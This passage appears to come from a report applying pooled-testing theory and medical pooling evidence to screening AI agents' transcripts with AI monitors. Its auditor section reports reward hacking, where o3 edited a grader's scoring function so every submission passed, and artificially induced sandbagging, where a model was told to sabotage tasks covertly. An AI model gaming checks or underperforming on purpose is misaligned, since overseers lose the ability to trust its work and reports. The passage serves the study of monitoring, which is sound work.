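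Much of the theory uses matrices with positive and negative entries, but a pooling matrix has only zeros and ones because an agent is either in a pool or not. *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements* (2016) shows that if no entry of x can be negative, suitable matrices of zeros and ones allow recovery by nonnegative least squares, which finds the nonnegative vector that best fits the results. The developer then does not have to choose λ.

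Compressed sensing and yes-or-no pooling both need on the order of k log n tests, so compressed sensing does not generally need fewer. It needs more tests than the best count-valued designs because its problem is harder: an unsafe agent's entry can be any size instead of always 1. Its advantages are that it estimates how much each agent contributes and uses the differences between positive results. Ghosh and colleagues combined it with COMP, first clearing everyone in a negative pool and then estimating the rest, and got far fewer false positives than with COMP alone.

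### What the result has to measure

Compressed sensing, unlike yes-or-no testing, requires a result that grows in a known way with the number or strength of the unsafe members. The relationship need not be linear. The COVID-19 test that Ghosh and colleagues used measures how many rounds of copying the viral material needs to reach a detectable level. Each round multiplies the material by a roughly known factor, so they could convert the number of rounds into a relative amount of virus. These amounts add up across the samples in a pool.

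Random variation in the copying multiplies the result instead of adding to it, so errors are larger in pools with more virus. Standard theory usually assumes additive noise, but *Performance Bounds for LASSO under Multiplicative Noise* (2023) analyses LASSO when the noise is multiplicative.

A monitor's score may not behave like an amount that adds up across agents. Suppose a monitor estimates the probability that a pool contains any misbehaviour, and gives 0.97 for a pool with one unsafe agent and 0.99 for a pool with three. These scores are so close that a small error would hide the difference. A developer could still set a threshold and treat the score as a yes-or-no result.

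Other kinds of result fall between these two. Aldridge and colleagues describe tropical group testing, in which the result of a pooled test is the level of its most defective member. A monitor that rated the worst behaviour anywhere in a pool would fit this model. A version of COMP gives each agent the mildest rating of any pool it appears in, since that pool would have been rated worse if the agent were worse. With random pools, this takes asymptotically the same number of tests as ordinary COMP, and it also recovers how serious each agent's behaviour is.

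A monitor might instead check the agents in a pool in a fixed order and report the first unsafe one it finds. *Small-Error Cascaded Group Testing* (2026) studies this kind of test. Its one-round design needs k ln(k/δ) tests to find all k defective items with an error probability of at most δ. If pools can be any size, finding a hundred unsafe agents with at most a 1% chance of error takes about 920 tests, regardless of the population size.

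### Limits on pool size

To find a hundred unsafe agents in a million, most of the designs above use pools of thousands of agents or more, and a real test may not detect one unsafe agent among so many. If a pool can hold at most G agents, any design needs at least n/G tests to include each of the n agents once. For a million agents and a limit of 100 per pool, that is 10,000 tests.

The limit is stricter for one-round designs. *Near-Optimal Sparsity-Constrained Group Testing* (Gebhard, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact number of tests needed in large populations when the maximum pool size, G, is fixed. If fewer than about √n of the n items are defective, the number is 2n/(G + 1). A million agents in pools of up to 100 would need about 19,800 tests. Two-stage pooling with pools of that size needs almost the same number, so the one-round design saves a round but hardly any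 tests. A design that splits its positive pools would need only about 10,700 tests.

A similar penalty applies to the test that identifies the first unsafe agent. *Small-Error Cascaded Group Testing* finds that limiting pools to G agents multiplies the number of tests in its design by 1/(1 − exp(−kG/n)). The denominator is approximately the chance that a pool of G contains at least one unsafe agent. In the running example, the factor is 1.6 for pools of 10,000, about 10 for pools of 1,000 and about 100 for pools of 100.

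### When a fixed share of agents is unsafe

One-round designs also lose their advantage as prevalence rises, and sooner than two-stage pooling does. In *Individual Testing is Optimal for Nonadaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime*, Aldridge (2018) proved that if each item is defective with the same probability p, regardless of population size, a one-round design with fewer tests than items cannot make the chance of error arbitrarily small.

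The proof concerns "totally disguised" agents. An agent is totally disguised if every pool containing it also contains some other agent that is unsafe. All of its pools then test positive whether it is safe or not, so the decoder has to guess. Small pools are less likely to disguise their members, but if there are fewer pools than agents, each agent appears in only a few of them. Large pools let each agent appear in more, but nearly all of them test positive. Aldridge showed that some agent always has at least a certain chance of being totally disguised, and that this minimum depends on p but not on the size of the population.

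The minimum error probability can be tiny. At a prevalence of 1%, Aldridge's formula gives a lower bound of only about 10⁻²³, which is too small to matter to a developer, so he warned that one-round designs might still be useful at low prevalence. Bay, Price and Scarlett (2020) gave a more practical result in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Probabilistic Group Testing in General Sparsity Regimes*. In large populations, a one-round design needs close to the larger of k log₂(n/k) and (k log₂ k)/ln 2 tests, or n tests if n is smaller. With noticeably fewer tests, the design almost always makes at least one error.

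| Prevalence p | Approximate pool size | One-round design, a million agents | Two-stage pooling | Lower bound for any design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1,000,000 | 426,000 | 286,000 |
| 2% | 35 | 412,000 | 274,000 | 141,000 |
| 1% | 69 | 192,000 | 196,000 | 81,000 |
| 0.1% | 690 | 14,400 | 63,000 | 11,400 |
| 0.01% | 6,900 | 1,470 | 20,000 | 1,470 |

The one-round figures are approximate because the formula leaves out smaller terms. At 0.01%, the formula gives 1,330, which is below the lower bound, so the table shows the bound instead. At the pool sizes shown, about half the pools test positive.

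For a million agents, one-round designs and two-stage pooling need about the same number of tests at a prevalence of 1%. At 0.1%, a one-round design needs less than a quarter as many tests as two-stage pooling. At 5%, it saves no tests compared with testing each agent individually, while two-stage pooling still saves more than half. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* (2026) suggests that the problem is even harder when a pool tests positive only if its number of defective items reaches a threshold of two or more.

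All these limits apply when every agent must be classified correctly. Aldridge and colleagues report that if a developer can tolerate a small share of mistakes, one-round designs can again need far fewer tests than individual testing, particularly when prevalence is low.

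## Test errors, dilution and intermittent misbehaviour

The calculations so far assume that every test result is correct. Every monitor that reads transcripts makes some mistakes, and how much they matter depends on their type.

### Random errors

Suppose first that the only errors are false positives, which occur at random in clean pools. A negative result then still proves that every agent in the pool is safe. COMP, the decoder that clears every member of a negative pool, still works but has fewer negative pools to use. Aldridge and colleagues show that if a share φ of clean pools test positive, COMP needs 1/(1 − φ) times as many tests. With φ at 5%, it needs about 3,950 random pools for a hundred unsafe agents in a million, up from 3,755 without errors.

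False negatives do COMP much more damage, because a single one clears an unsafe agent. In the design with 5,000 random pools, each agent belongs to about 50 of them. If a pool with unsafe members has a 2% chance of testing negative, the chance that all of an unsafe agent's pools test positive is only about 37%, so COMP would clear about 63 of the 100 unsafe agents.

A decoder can avoid this by counting each agent's negative results instead of relying on any single one. Suppose clean pools also have a 5% chance of testing positive. About 98% of an unsafe agent's pools should then test positive, compared with about 64% of a safe agent's. If every agent belongs to exactly 50 pools and the developer flags agents with at most five negative results, the developer would flag about 30 safe agents and probably miss no unsafe ones, using the same 5,000 tests. Aldridge and colleagues call this kind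 of decoder noisy COMP. It works only if errors are independent from pool to pool and the test can detect one unsafe agent among 10,000.

With the best possible decoder, random errors raise the minimum number of tests only moderately. For a few unsafe agents in a very large population, a formula in Aldridge and colleagues gives 40% more tests if 5% of results are wrong, whether false positives or false negatives. If the only errors are false positives, a formula in Laarhoven's *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (2014) gives about 17% more tests at the same error rate.

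In two-stage pooling, false positives add follow-up tests, but false negatives remove them, because nobody follows up a pool that the monitor has missed. A less sensitive test therefore makes the design look more efficient. *Correlation Improves Group Testing* (Wan, Zhang and Frazier, 2021) avoids this problem by counting infections found per test instead of people screened per test.

### How accurate AI auditors are

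Hall and Thompson measured how well AI models, acting as auditors, catch misbehaviour in agents' transcripts. Their main source was MALT, a dataset that METR (2025) assembled from 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. They looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. All the auditors flagged one case of reward hacking by OpenAI's o3, which had to build a system that could solve a programming-contest problem. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader, and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass.

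The auditors were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had already tried, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused the task. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking.

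These figures come from a small and partly artificial set of cases. MALT has 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so each one accounts for about one percentage point. METR looked for natural sandbagging and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks without getting caught and had another model delete any mention of the instructions from the transcripts. METR warns that these examples are often obvious, and that some sandbagging probably leaves no trace in a transcript.

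Hall and Thompson also found that trying to catch more cases produced more false alarms. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples of good and bad behaviour and found the same trade-off, as well as large differences between models. False alarms matter less for estimating averages, the use that Hall and Thompson favour, because a developer can subtract the expected number without working out which alarms are false.

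Comparing the share of transcripts flagged with the false-positive rate works well when misbehaviour is fairly common. If 3% of agents are unsafe, an auditor with 98% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate flags 7.8% of transcripts, well above the 5% it would flag if all were safe. If 0.1% are unsafe, it flags 5.09%, and a developer could detect the difference only by knowing the false-positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. People reviewed only 1,014 of MALT's harmless transcripts, and a 5% rate measured on that many has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, seven times the 0.1% prevalence.

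### False alarms when unsafe agents are rare

Suppose 1,000 agents in a million are unsafe and the monitor has the same 98% sensitivity and 5% false-positive rate. Testing every agent individually finds 980 unsafe agents and raises 49,950 false alarms, so only one alarm in 52 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. A monitor with that rate would raise about one false alarm on MALT's 1,014 reviewed transcripts, so the dataset is too small to confirm that a monitor has achieved it.

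Now suppose the developer uses two-stage pooling with pools of 30, and the pooled test has the same error rates as the individual one.

1. The developer tests 33,333 pools. About 986 of them contain an unsafe agent, and 966 of those test positive. About 1,617 clean pools also test positive.
2. The developer individually tests the 77,500 agents in the positive pools. This finds about 960 unsafe agents, because each has to test positive twice and 98% of 98% is 96%.
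3. About 76,500 of the agents in the second stage are safe, and 5% of them, or about 3,800, raise a false alarm.

The total is about 111,000 tests, or 0.11 per agent, and one alarm in five is real. On these assumptions, the developer does a ninth of the testing and gets a thirteenth of the false alarms, but misses 20 more unsafe agents.

The loss is larger with a weaker monitor. If sensitivity is 80%, as it is for sandbagging, individual testing finds 800 unsafe agents and two-stage pooling finds 640.

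The false-positive rate also limits how much pooling can save. About 5% of clean pools test positive however rare unsafe agents are, so about 5% of agents need a follow-up test. At a prevalence of 0.001%, two-stage pooling of a million agents takes at least 56,000 tests with these error rates, compared with 6,300 without errors.

### When the monitor repeats its mistakes

Most of the drop in false alarms comes from checking an agent twice before raising an alarm, not from pooling. The developer could do the same without pools by testing every agent individually and then retesting the flagged ones.

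| Design | Tests | Unsafe agents found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One individual test | 1,000,000 | 980 | 49,950 |
| Individual test, then a second for flagged agents | 1,051,000 | 960 | 2,500 |
| Pools of 30, then an individual test | 111,000 | 960 | 3,800 |
| Pools of 30, then up to two individual tests | 116,000 | 941 | 190 |
| Pools of 30, if the monitor repeats every mistake | 825,000 | 980 | 49,950 |
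| Pools of 5, if the monitor repeats every mistake | 430,000 | 980 | 49,950 |

Two individual tests raise fewer false alarms than a pooled test followed by an individual one, because a safe agent that shares a pool with an unsafe one is usually sent on to the individual test. Pooling saves tests, provided a pooled test takes no more resources than an individual one. It also makes a third check take very little extra work, as about 4,800 more tests would reduce the false alarms from 3,800 to 190.

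Overlapping pools can also make up for an inaccurate test. Cuturi and Vert simulated a population of 70 people, 2% of them infected, and a test with 85% sensitivity and a 3% false-positive rate. Their method uses each result as evidence when choosing the next pools. With 24 pooled tests in three rounds, it did significantly better than 70 individual tests.

All of this requires the monitor's errors to be independent from one reading to the next, and they may not be. An agent whose job is to test a company's defences will look suspicious every time the same model reads its transcript. If a model adopts the point of view of the agent it is reading about, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in METR's investigation, a second reading could easily go wrong in the same way.

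In the extreme case, the monitor always gives the same result for a given transcript, and a pool tests positive whenever it contains a transcript that the monitor would flag on its own. Two-stage pooling then flags exactly the same agents as individual testing, including all 49,950 false alarms. It also loses most of its reduction in tests, because the number of tests now depends mainly on the 5.1% of agents that the monitor flags, rather than the 0.1% that are unsafe. About 79% of pools of 30 would test positive. Even the best pool size, five, would need 430,000 tests.

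Real monitors presumably fall between these extremes, and a developer can find out where by running a monitor twice on transcripts known to be harmless. On MALT's 1,014 such transcripts, a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 51 each time. It would flag only two or three transcripts both times if its errors were independent, and the same 51 if it always repeated them.

A different model in the second stage might make different mistakes, and so might the same model with more evidence. METR found that access to an agent's private reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging, though it made little difference for reward hacking. Without a change like these, the monitor will miss the same kinds of misbehaviour every time.

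### Dilution

The example also assumed that a test of 30 agents is as sensitive as a test of one. Hwang (1976) dropped this assumption in *Group Testing with a Dilution Effect*. In Hwang's model, a group with a few defective items may pass as clean, especially if the group is large. Hwang assigned a loss to each such mistake and worked out the group size that minimises the expected cost of two-stage pooling.

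Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor's sensitivity is 98% for a single agent and falls by three percentage points each time the pool size doubles. The false-positive rate stays at 5%, and 1,000 agents in a million are unsafe, as before.

| Pool size | Sensitivity of the pooled test | Tests | Unsafe agents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 83% | 106,000 | 813 |
| 16 | 86% | 125,000 | 843 |
| 8 | 89% | 182,000 | 872 |

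Going from pools of 32 to pools of 16 takes about 660 more tests for each extra unsafe agent found, and going from 16 to 8 takes about 1,900. If missing an unsafe agent is as bad as running 1,000 extra tests, pools of 16 are the best of the three sizes.

Dilution is a bigger threat to designs that use pools of thousands. Most theory of noisy group testing assumes that harmless items don't affect the result, however many there are. Aldridge and colleagues cite examples by Furon in which this assumption fails and the number of tests needed grows much faster than the counting bound.

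Rarity makes dilution worse because a pool that should test positive then usually has only one positive member. *Group Testing with Consideration of the Dilution Effect*, a simulation study based on COVID-19 test data, found that larger groups raised the miss rate significantly when the infection rate was relatively low. Wan and colleagues proved that a laboratory can recover some sensitivity by pooling people who are likely to be infected at the same time, such as household members. Fewer pools then contain an infection, but the positive pools contain more infections and are easier to detect. The laboratory finds more infections per test, though it may screen fewer people per test because it detects more positive pools and has to follow them up. A developer could similarly pool agents that share a task or a set of instructions, if such agents tend to misbehave together.

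How quickly sensitivity falls in practice depends on the test, and laboratory assays and language models need separate measurements.

### Agents that misbehave only some of the time

An unsafe agent may work honestly for nine sessions and cheat in the tenth, perhaps because only the tenth task was impossible. Even a perfect monitor would find nothing in the transcripts of the first nine. Blood testing mostly avoids this problem because an infected person's sample normally contains the infection whenever it is taken.

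Suppose each of the 1,000 unsafe agents misbehaves in one session out of ten, at random. A monitor with 98% sensitivity that reads one session per agent has a 9.8% chance of catching a given unsafe agent. If an agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe before the check, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 1 in 1,110. If unsafe agents misbehaved in every session, the same result would lower it to about 1 in 47,000.

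Checking more sessions raises the chance of catching an unsafe agent. If a single check catches the agent with probability s, then r independent checks catch it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − s)^r. The amount of testing rises in proportion to r. If the developer flags every agent that tests positive even once, false alarms also rise in proportion to r at first.

| Sessions checked per agent | Tests | Unsafe agents caught misbehaving | Safe agents flagged |
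|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 98 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 5 million | 403 | 226,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 644 | 401,000 |
| 30 | 30 million | 955 | 785,000 |

Counting each agent's alarms is better than flagging it at the first one. An agent that misbehaves in a tenth of its sessions would raise an alarm in about 14% of them, including false alarms in sessions where it behaves safely, compared with 5% for a safe agent. But telling these rates apart takes a lot of data. Even with a hundred sessions from every agent, flagging those with at least 11 alarms would find about 86% of the unsafe agents and would also wrongly flag about 11,500 safe ones.

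Pooling looks more attractive here, because the developer can use the tests it saves to check more sessions. Suppose the developer runs two-stage pooling, with pools of 30, on ten sessions from each agent. If errors are independent and a pooled test is as accurate as a single one and takes no more resources, this requires about 861,000 tests, fewer than checking every agent individually once. It catches about 636 of the unsafe agents, compared with 98 for the individual check, and raises about 26,000 false alarms, compared with 50,000.

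The follow-up test has to examine the same session as the pooled test. If the developer watches a new session instead, an unsafe agent will probably behave well, and one round of two-stage pooling will catch about 10 of the 1,000 unsafe agents instead of 96. The drawback is that the monitor may repeat its mistakes when it rereads the same transcript, and a new session is the obvious way to prevent that.

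One-round designs can allow for intermittent misbehaviour when the developer chooses the pools. Arpino, Grometto and Bandeira (2021), in *Group Testing in the High Dilution Regime*, studied a model in which each defective item has a fixed probability q of having no effect on any given test, independently of everything else. (Information theorists call this dilution noise, although q doesn't depend on the size of the pool.) When q is small, the design needs only slightly more tests, about 11% more at q = 5% by Laarhoven's formula.

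When q is large, the number of tests needed depends heavily on pool size. If the developer keeps the pools that would be best for constant misbehaviour, the number grows in proportion to 1/(1 − q)². Arpino and colleagues showed that with larger pools it grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − q). For agents that misbehave one time in ten, q is 0.9, so the two factors are 100 and 10. Larger pools help because only a tenth of the unsafe agents are active in any test, so a pool needs ten times as many members to have an even chance of testing positive. With a hundred unsafe agents in a million, the pool size would rise from about 6,900 to about 69,000, which would make any dilution in Hwang's sense much worse.

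One small advantage of intermittent misbehaviour, which Arpino and colleagues also point out, is that repeating the same pooled test gives some information about how many unsafe agents are in the pool. If each unsafe agent independently misbehaves a tenth of the time, a pool with one tests positive in 10% of repeats, and a pool with two in 19%.

Harmless agents can be inconsistent too. Mazumdar and Mohajer, in *Group Testing with Unreliable Elements*, analysed populations with "pretenders", harmless items that sometimes look defective. With t defective items and τ pretenders that each look defective in a share a of tests, the number of tests needed to find nearly all the defective items is roughly proportional to t + aτ. If 1,000 agents are unsafe and 50,000 safe ones look suspicious a tenth of the time, the developer needs about six times as many tests as without the pretenders. The pools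 also have to be about a sixth of the size, because otherwise nearly every pool would contain an agent that looked unsafe. This conflicts with the reason to use larger pools when some unsafe agents misbehave only intermittently.

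## What medical testing shows about pooling in practice

Medical laboratories have screened millions of people with pooled tests, and several have published the savings from pooling and the infections it missed. Most of the figures come from screening for HIV and from the COVID-19 pandemic. The tests copy a virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect, usually by PCR (polymerase chain reaction), which roughly doubles the material in each cycle.

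### Two-stage pooling in Jerusalem

Between March and September 2020, the Hadassah Medical Center in Jerusalem used Dorfman's two-stage design on 133,816 COVID-19 samples, more than 95% of them from people without symptoms. The hospital used pools of eight when infections were rare and pools of five when they were more common. Barak, Ben-Ami and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Lessons from applied large-scale pooling*.

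| | Pools of eight | Pools of five |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 117,576 | 16,240 |
| Share of samples positive | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| Share of pools positive | 9.3% | 22.1% |
| Tests used, including follow-up | 25,633 | 6,833 |
| Tests per sample | 0.218 | 0.421 |
| Tests per sample by the two-stage formula | 0.253 | 0.457 |

The laboratory used 32,466 tests, 76% fewer than individual testing would have taken. About 4% to 5% of the positive pools contained no positive sample, partly because the laboratory set a permissive threshold to avoid missing infections.

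It is less clear how many infections the pools missed, because the hospital did not test everyone individually. As a check, the laboratory retested 1,109 samples from 139 negative pools and found one infection. At that rate, the roughly 119,000 samples in all the negative pools would include about 110 missed infections, compared with the 2,929 the hospital found. But because this estimate is based on a single case, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from three to 600.

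Other programmes were smaller or published less detail. *Active Surveillance of Asymptomatic, Presymptomatic, and Oligosymptomatic SARS-CoV-2-Infected Individuals* describes a programme in 153 care homes, prisons and similar institutions in the Province of Buenos Aires. The programme tested 4,936 samples in 822 pools and needed 50% to 86% fewer tests than individual testing, depending on the prevalence. *Implementation of Antibody Rapid Diagnostic Testing versus Real-Time Reverse Transcription-PCR Sample Pooling* reports that Ghana pooled up to ten samples at a time as part of its national testing, when 3.77% of its tests were positive.

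Hogan and colleagues at Stanford used pools to find out whether the virus was already spreading in the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2020. According to a University of Washington summary, they tested 2,888 stored respiratory samples from January and February in 292 pools of about ten. This was a one-off search, not a routine service for patients.

### Screening for recent HIV infection

People who have just caught HIV usually carry a lot of virus but have not yet produced the antibodies that standard tests detect. They are especially infectious during this gap, which lasts one to two months according to UNC School of Public Health's *New UNC, health department research shows added HIV screening should protect uninfected* (2005). A test for the virus itself can find these acute infections, but they are so rare that testing everyone individually would be very wasteful.

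North Carolina therefore gave everyone an individual antibody test, then pooled the negative samples, 90 at a time, and tested the pools for the virus itself. *Detection of acute infections during HIV testing in North Carolina* covers the first year, when 109,250 people took part. The antibody tests identified 583 infections. Pooled testing found another 23 and produced two false positives.

Among the people with negative antibody tests, about one in 4,700 had an acute infection. The two-stage formula gives a best pool size of about 70 at that prevalence, close to the 90 the state used. Pools of 90 would take about 1,200 tests in the first stage. If the 23 infections were all in different pools, testing everyone in those pools would take about 2,100 more, for a total of 3,300 tests instead of 109,000.

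The state had first tried the method in a smaller pilot, described in *Real-time, Universal Screening for Acute HIV Infection* (Pilcher, McPherson and colleagues, 2002). Pilcher and colleagues found four acute infections among about 8,200 samples, a rate of 4.9 per 10,000, with only 147 tests for the virus. Two-stage pooling would have needed at least 181 tests, even if all four infections were in one pool, so the laboratory must have split its positive pools into smaller ones before testing individuals.

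Pooled HIV screening entered routine use in North Carolina, which in 2005 made it standard for all samples from publicly funded sites. Kuruc, Cope and colleagues report in *Ten Years of Screening and Testing for Acute HIV Infection* that about 1.8 million tests from 2003 to 2012 led to 6,869 HIV diagnoses, of which 236 were acute infections. Not all of the 236 came from pools, because the laboratory tested samples with ambiguous antibody results individually.

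Blood banks were already using pooled tests for the same purpose. Pilcher and colleagues noted in 2002 that tests for HIV's genetic material were in wide use on donated blood, and according to the UNC release, this kind of screening examines samples in groups. Pooling suits blood donors particularly well because few of them are infected.

### What dilution does to PCR

Laboratories measure the amount of virus in a sample by its cycle threshold (Ct), the number of PCR cycles needed to detect the virus. A lower Ct means more virus, and halving the concentration adds about one cycle. If one infected sample is pooled with g − 1 clean ones, it should therefore take log₂ g more cycles to detect than it would alone.

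The Jerusalem laboratory's test had a practical limit of 40 cycles. Pooling eight samples adds three cycles, so the test should miss a single infected sample whose Ct would be above 37 if tested alone. The same calculation gives the limits for other pool sizes.

| Pool size | Extra cycles | Highest Ct detectable with a 40-cycle limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 37.7 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 37.0 |
| 32 | 5.0 | 35.0 |
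| 81 | 6.3 | 33.7 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 33.4 |

The measurements agree well with this theory. In about 900 pools of eight with one infected sample each, Barak and colleagues found an average increase of 2.9 cycles. *A strategy for finding people infected with SARS-CoV-2* (Mutesa, Ndishimye and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Rwanda that diluted six positive samples 20-, 50- and 100-fold with negative ones. Going from 50-fold to 100-fold added 1.0 cycles for one viral gene and 1.1 for another, and all six samples still tested positive at 100-fold.

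But six successes are weak evidence about sensitivity. A test that missed one infected sample in five would still detect six out of six about a quarter of the time. Mutesa and colleagues first estimated, from the range of viral loads among Rwandan patients, that the test would keep a sensitivity of at least 90% in pools of 100. They later lowered this estimate to between 77% and 85%, depending on the gene. *Nucleic Acid and Immunological Diagnostics for SARS-CoV-2* cites an early Israeli study that estimated a false-negative rate of 10% for pools of 32.

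The number of extra cycles depends only on the pool size, but the number of missed patients also depends on how many patients have viral loads near the detection limit. Pooling misses few infections in a population where nearly everyone infected has a Ct below 30, and many more where a lot of people are recovering. In *Evaluation of efficiency and sensitivity of 1D and 2D sample pooling strategies*, Verwilt, Hellemans and colleagues (2022) simulated different designs with data from 9,673 positive cases and found that the trade-off between savings and sensitivity depended on who was being tested.

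Barak and colleagues thought the loss of three cycles was acceptable because people with very little virus are less likely to infect others. This is reasonable for people who are recovering. But Mutesa and colleagues point out that viral loads are also low at the start of an infection, and those people may soon become very infectious. Testing them again a few days later would help, and the tests saved by pooling could be used for this.

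Dilution is less of a problem in acute HIV infection, where virus levels are typically very high, but it still affects the choice of pool size. A clinic in San Francisco used pools of ten with a test that could detect 75 copies of the virus's genetic material in an undiluted sample, which implies that a positive sample pooled with nine negative ones would need about 750 copies to be detected. *Performance of Risk-Based Criteria for Targeting Acute HIV Screening in San Francisco* describes this pool size as a compromise between the lower cost of large pools and the better sensitivity and faster results of small ones.

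### When infected people arrive together

The Jerusalem hospital needed fewer tests than the two-stage formula predicts because infected samples tended to fall into the same pools, while the formula assumes they are distributed at random. Samples came in batches from colleges, nursing homes and groups of health workers, and the laboratory pooled them in the order they arrived, so family members and roommates often ended up in the same pool.

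If the infected samples had been scattered at random, 12.8% of the pools of eight would have contained at least one, but only 9.3% tested positive. Positive pools contained an average of 1.46 infected samples, compared with 1.06 under random scattering. The laboratory therefore found the same infections while following up about a quarter fewer pools than random scattering would have required.

Clustering also helped the laboratory find weak infections. The sample with the most virus largely determines a pool's Ct, so one strongly positive sample leads the laboratory to test every sample in the pool individually. Barak and colleagues call the weakly positive samples found this way "hitchhikers". Many had a Ct above 37, and a pool of eight would probably have missed them if they had been its only positive sample. Wan and colleagues had predicted this effect for household members in the same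 pool.

A laboratory can create some of this clustering deliberately. *Smart pooling* describes a system that predicts each person's risk of infection and puts people with similar risks together. At a prevalence of 5%, the system is projected to use 0.36 tests per sample, compared with 0.43 for ordinary two-stage pooling at the best pool size. It is also projected to save a few tests at prevalences as high as 50%, where ordinary pooling saves none. Savings are possible above Ungar's cutoff of 38.2% because that cutoff applies when everyone has the same probability of infection.

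When infected samples cluster in the same pool, a pooled test can look more sensitive than it would be for an isolated infection. Wang, Hogan and colleagues took care to avoid this in a Stanford trial on 1,648 samples in the summer of 2020. Samples from research studies arrived in daily batches, and the laboratory spread each batch evenly among the pools to keep the samples in a pool independent of one another (*Performance of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests*).

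### Overlapping pools in real laboratories

Mutesa and colleagues proposed a version of the grid design with more than two dimensions, which they call a hypercube. For a group of 81 people, it works like this:

1. The laboratory mixes all 81 samples and tests the mixture. If the result is negative, everyone is clear.
2. If it is positive, the laboratory gives each person a position in a 3×3×3×3 grid. The grid can be cut into three slices in each of its four directions, which makes twelve pools of 27.
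3. The laboratory tests the twelve pools at the same time. If one person is infected, exactly one slice in each direction tests positive, and together the four slices give that person's position.
4. If several people are infected, the results may be ambiguous and a further round of slices may be necessary.

At a prevalence of 0.43%, about the highest at which groups of 81 are efficient, the first round of slices is enough in about 93% of cases.

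In theory, the hypercube saves far more tests than two-stage pooling when infections are rare, but it uses very large groups. The best group size is about 0.35/p, where p is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.01%, that means groups of 3,500 and about 2,400 tests for a million people. With groups of 81, close to the largest dilution that the Rwandan experiments covered, the same million people would need about 13,500 tests.

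Rwanda adopted pooled testing as a national strategy and used it to screen air passengers. In one round, it tested 1,280 people with 64 tests, exactly one for every 20 people, which suggests that no pool needed a follow-up. This shows that pooling can clear many healthy people with few tests, but it provides little evidence of how well the slices identify infected people.

A pilot with a South African rugby team has the same limitation. Singh, Anyaneji and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of an efficient SARS-CoV-2 specimen pooling strategy*, tested 968 samples over eight weeks in 24 groups of 27 or 81. All the groups were negative, so the laboratory did not have to test any slices until the ninth week. In separate experiments, the researchers pooled one positive sample with 80 negative ones eight times. Six of the eight pools tested positive, and both of the missed samples had a Ct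 above 32.

P-BEST was the overlapping design used on by far the most patients. *Group testing performance evaluation for SARS-CoV-2 massive scale screening and testing* describes its original version, which put each sample in six pools and used one-eighth as many tests as individual testing. Three large Israeli laboratories then used P-BEST routinely from January 2021 to January 2022. *High capacity clinical SARS-CoV-2 molecular testing using combinatorial pooling* (Zismanov, Shalem and colleagues, 2024) reports that the laboratories tested 837,138 samples with 270,095 PCR tests, 68% fewer than individual testing would have needed. If the test count leaves out individual retests of uncertain samples, the reduction was about 64%.

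P-BEST measures the amount of virus in each pool and looks for the smallest set of infected samples that would explain the measurements. It reports a sample as positive only if all its pools are strongly positive and at least one of them contains no other suspected positive. The laboratory tests the remaining suspected positives individually, and in practice these were 3.4% of samples.

Before approving P-BEST, the Israeli health ministry required each laboratory to compare it with individual tests. Of 3,636 samples, 141 were clearly positive. P-BEST reported 97 of these as positive, marked 43 for retesting and missed one, which may have deteriorated in the 18 hours between the two tests. It also missed five of 13 weak positives, which the ministry did not require it to find. It reported no negative sample as positive.

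The laboratories switched between designs as prevalence changed. P-BEST used fewer tests than the best two-stage design at low prevalence, but not at high prevalence.

| Highest recommended prevalence | P-BEST design | P-BEST tests per sample, before retests | Two-stage formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 samples in 10 pools | 0.125 | 0.196 |
| 2% | 384 samples in 94 pools | 0.245 | 0.274 |
| 4% | 282 samples in 94 pools | 0.333 | 0.384 |
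| 6% | 372 samples in 186 pools | 0.500 | 0.466 |
| 10% | 282 samples in 188 pools | 0.667 | 0.594 |

In theory, a one-round design with yes-or-no results saves no tests at 5% prevalence if it must classify everyone correctly. P-BEST could still save tests because it used the amount of virus and left uncertain cases for a second round.

Clustering helped the Jerusalem hospital but caused problems for P-BEST. Each design can handle only a certain number of infected samples per run, and an infected family can push a run over the limit. During one wave of infections, 7% of the runs produced 60% of the samples that needed retesting. Most of these runs had too many infected samples because staff had included high-risk samples that they should have tested individually.

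Much less evidence supports Tapestry, the compressed-sensing method of Ghosh and colleagues. Its main design puts 961 samples into 93 pools. Each sample goes into three pools, and no two samples share more than one. In simulations with ten infected samples, its sensitivity and specificity were both at least 99%, while two-stage pooling would have needed about 192 tests.

The laboratory experiments were far smaller. Each used 40 to 120 samples with at most four positives, which the researchers made by adding viral RNA. With two positives among 60 or 120 samples, every version of the decoder found both and raised at most one false alarm. With four positives among 40 samples, COMP found all four but also flagged three clean samples, and the compressed-sensing decoders missed one or two. *AC-DC* (2020) points out that these experiments used controlled amounts of virus, so they did not show whether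 the method would work on real patients. Zismanov and colleagues knew of no clinical use of Tapestry or of several similar one-round methods.

### When laboratories changed or dropped pooling

The Jerusalem hospital adjusted its pool size to the prevalence. Each week it predicted the share of positive samples from the previous week's rate among pooled samples, which predicted it better than the rate among people tested individually. As the share rose from about 1% to about 6%, the laboratory moved from pools of eight to pools of five.

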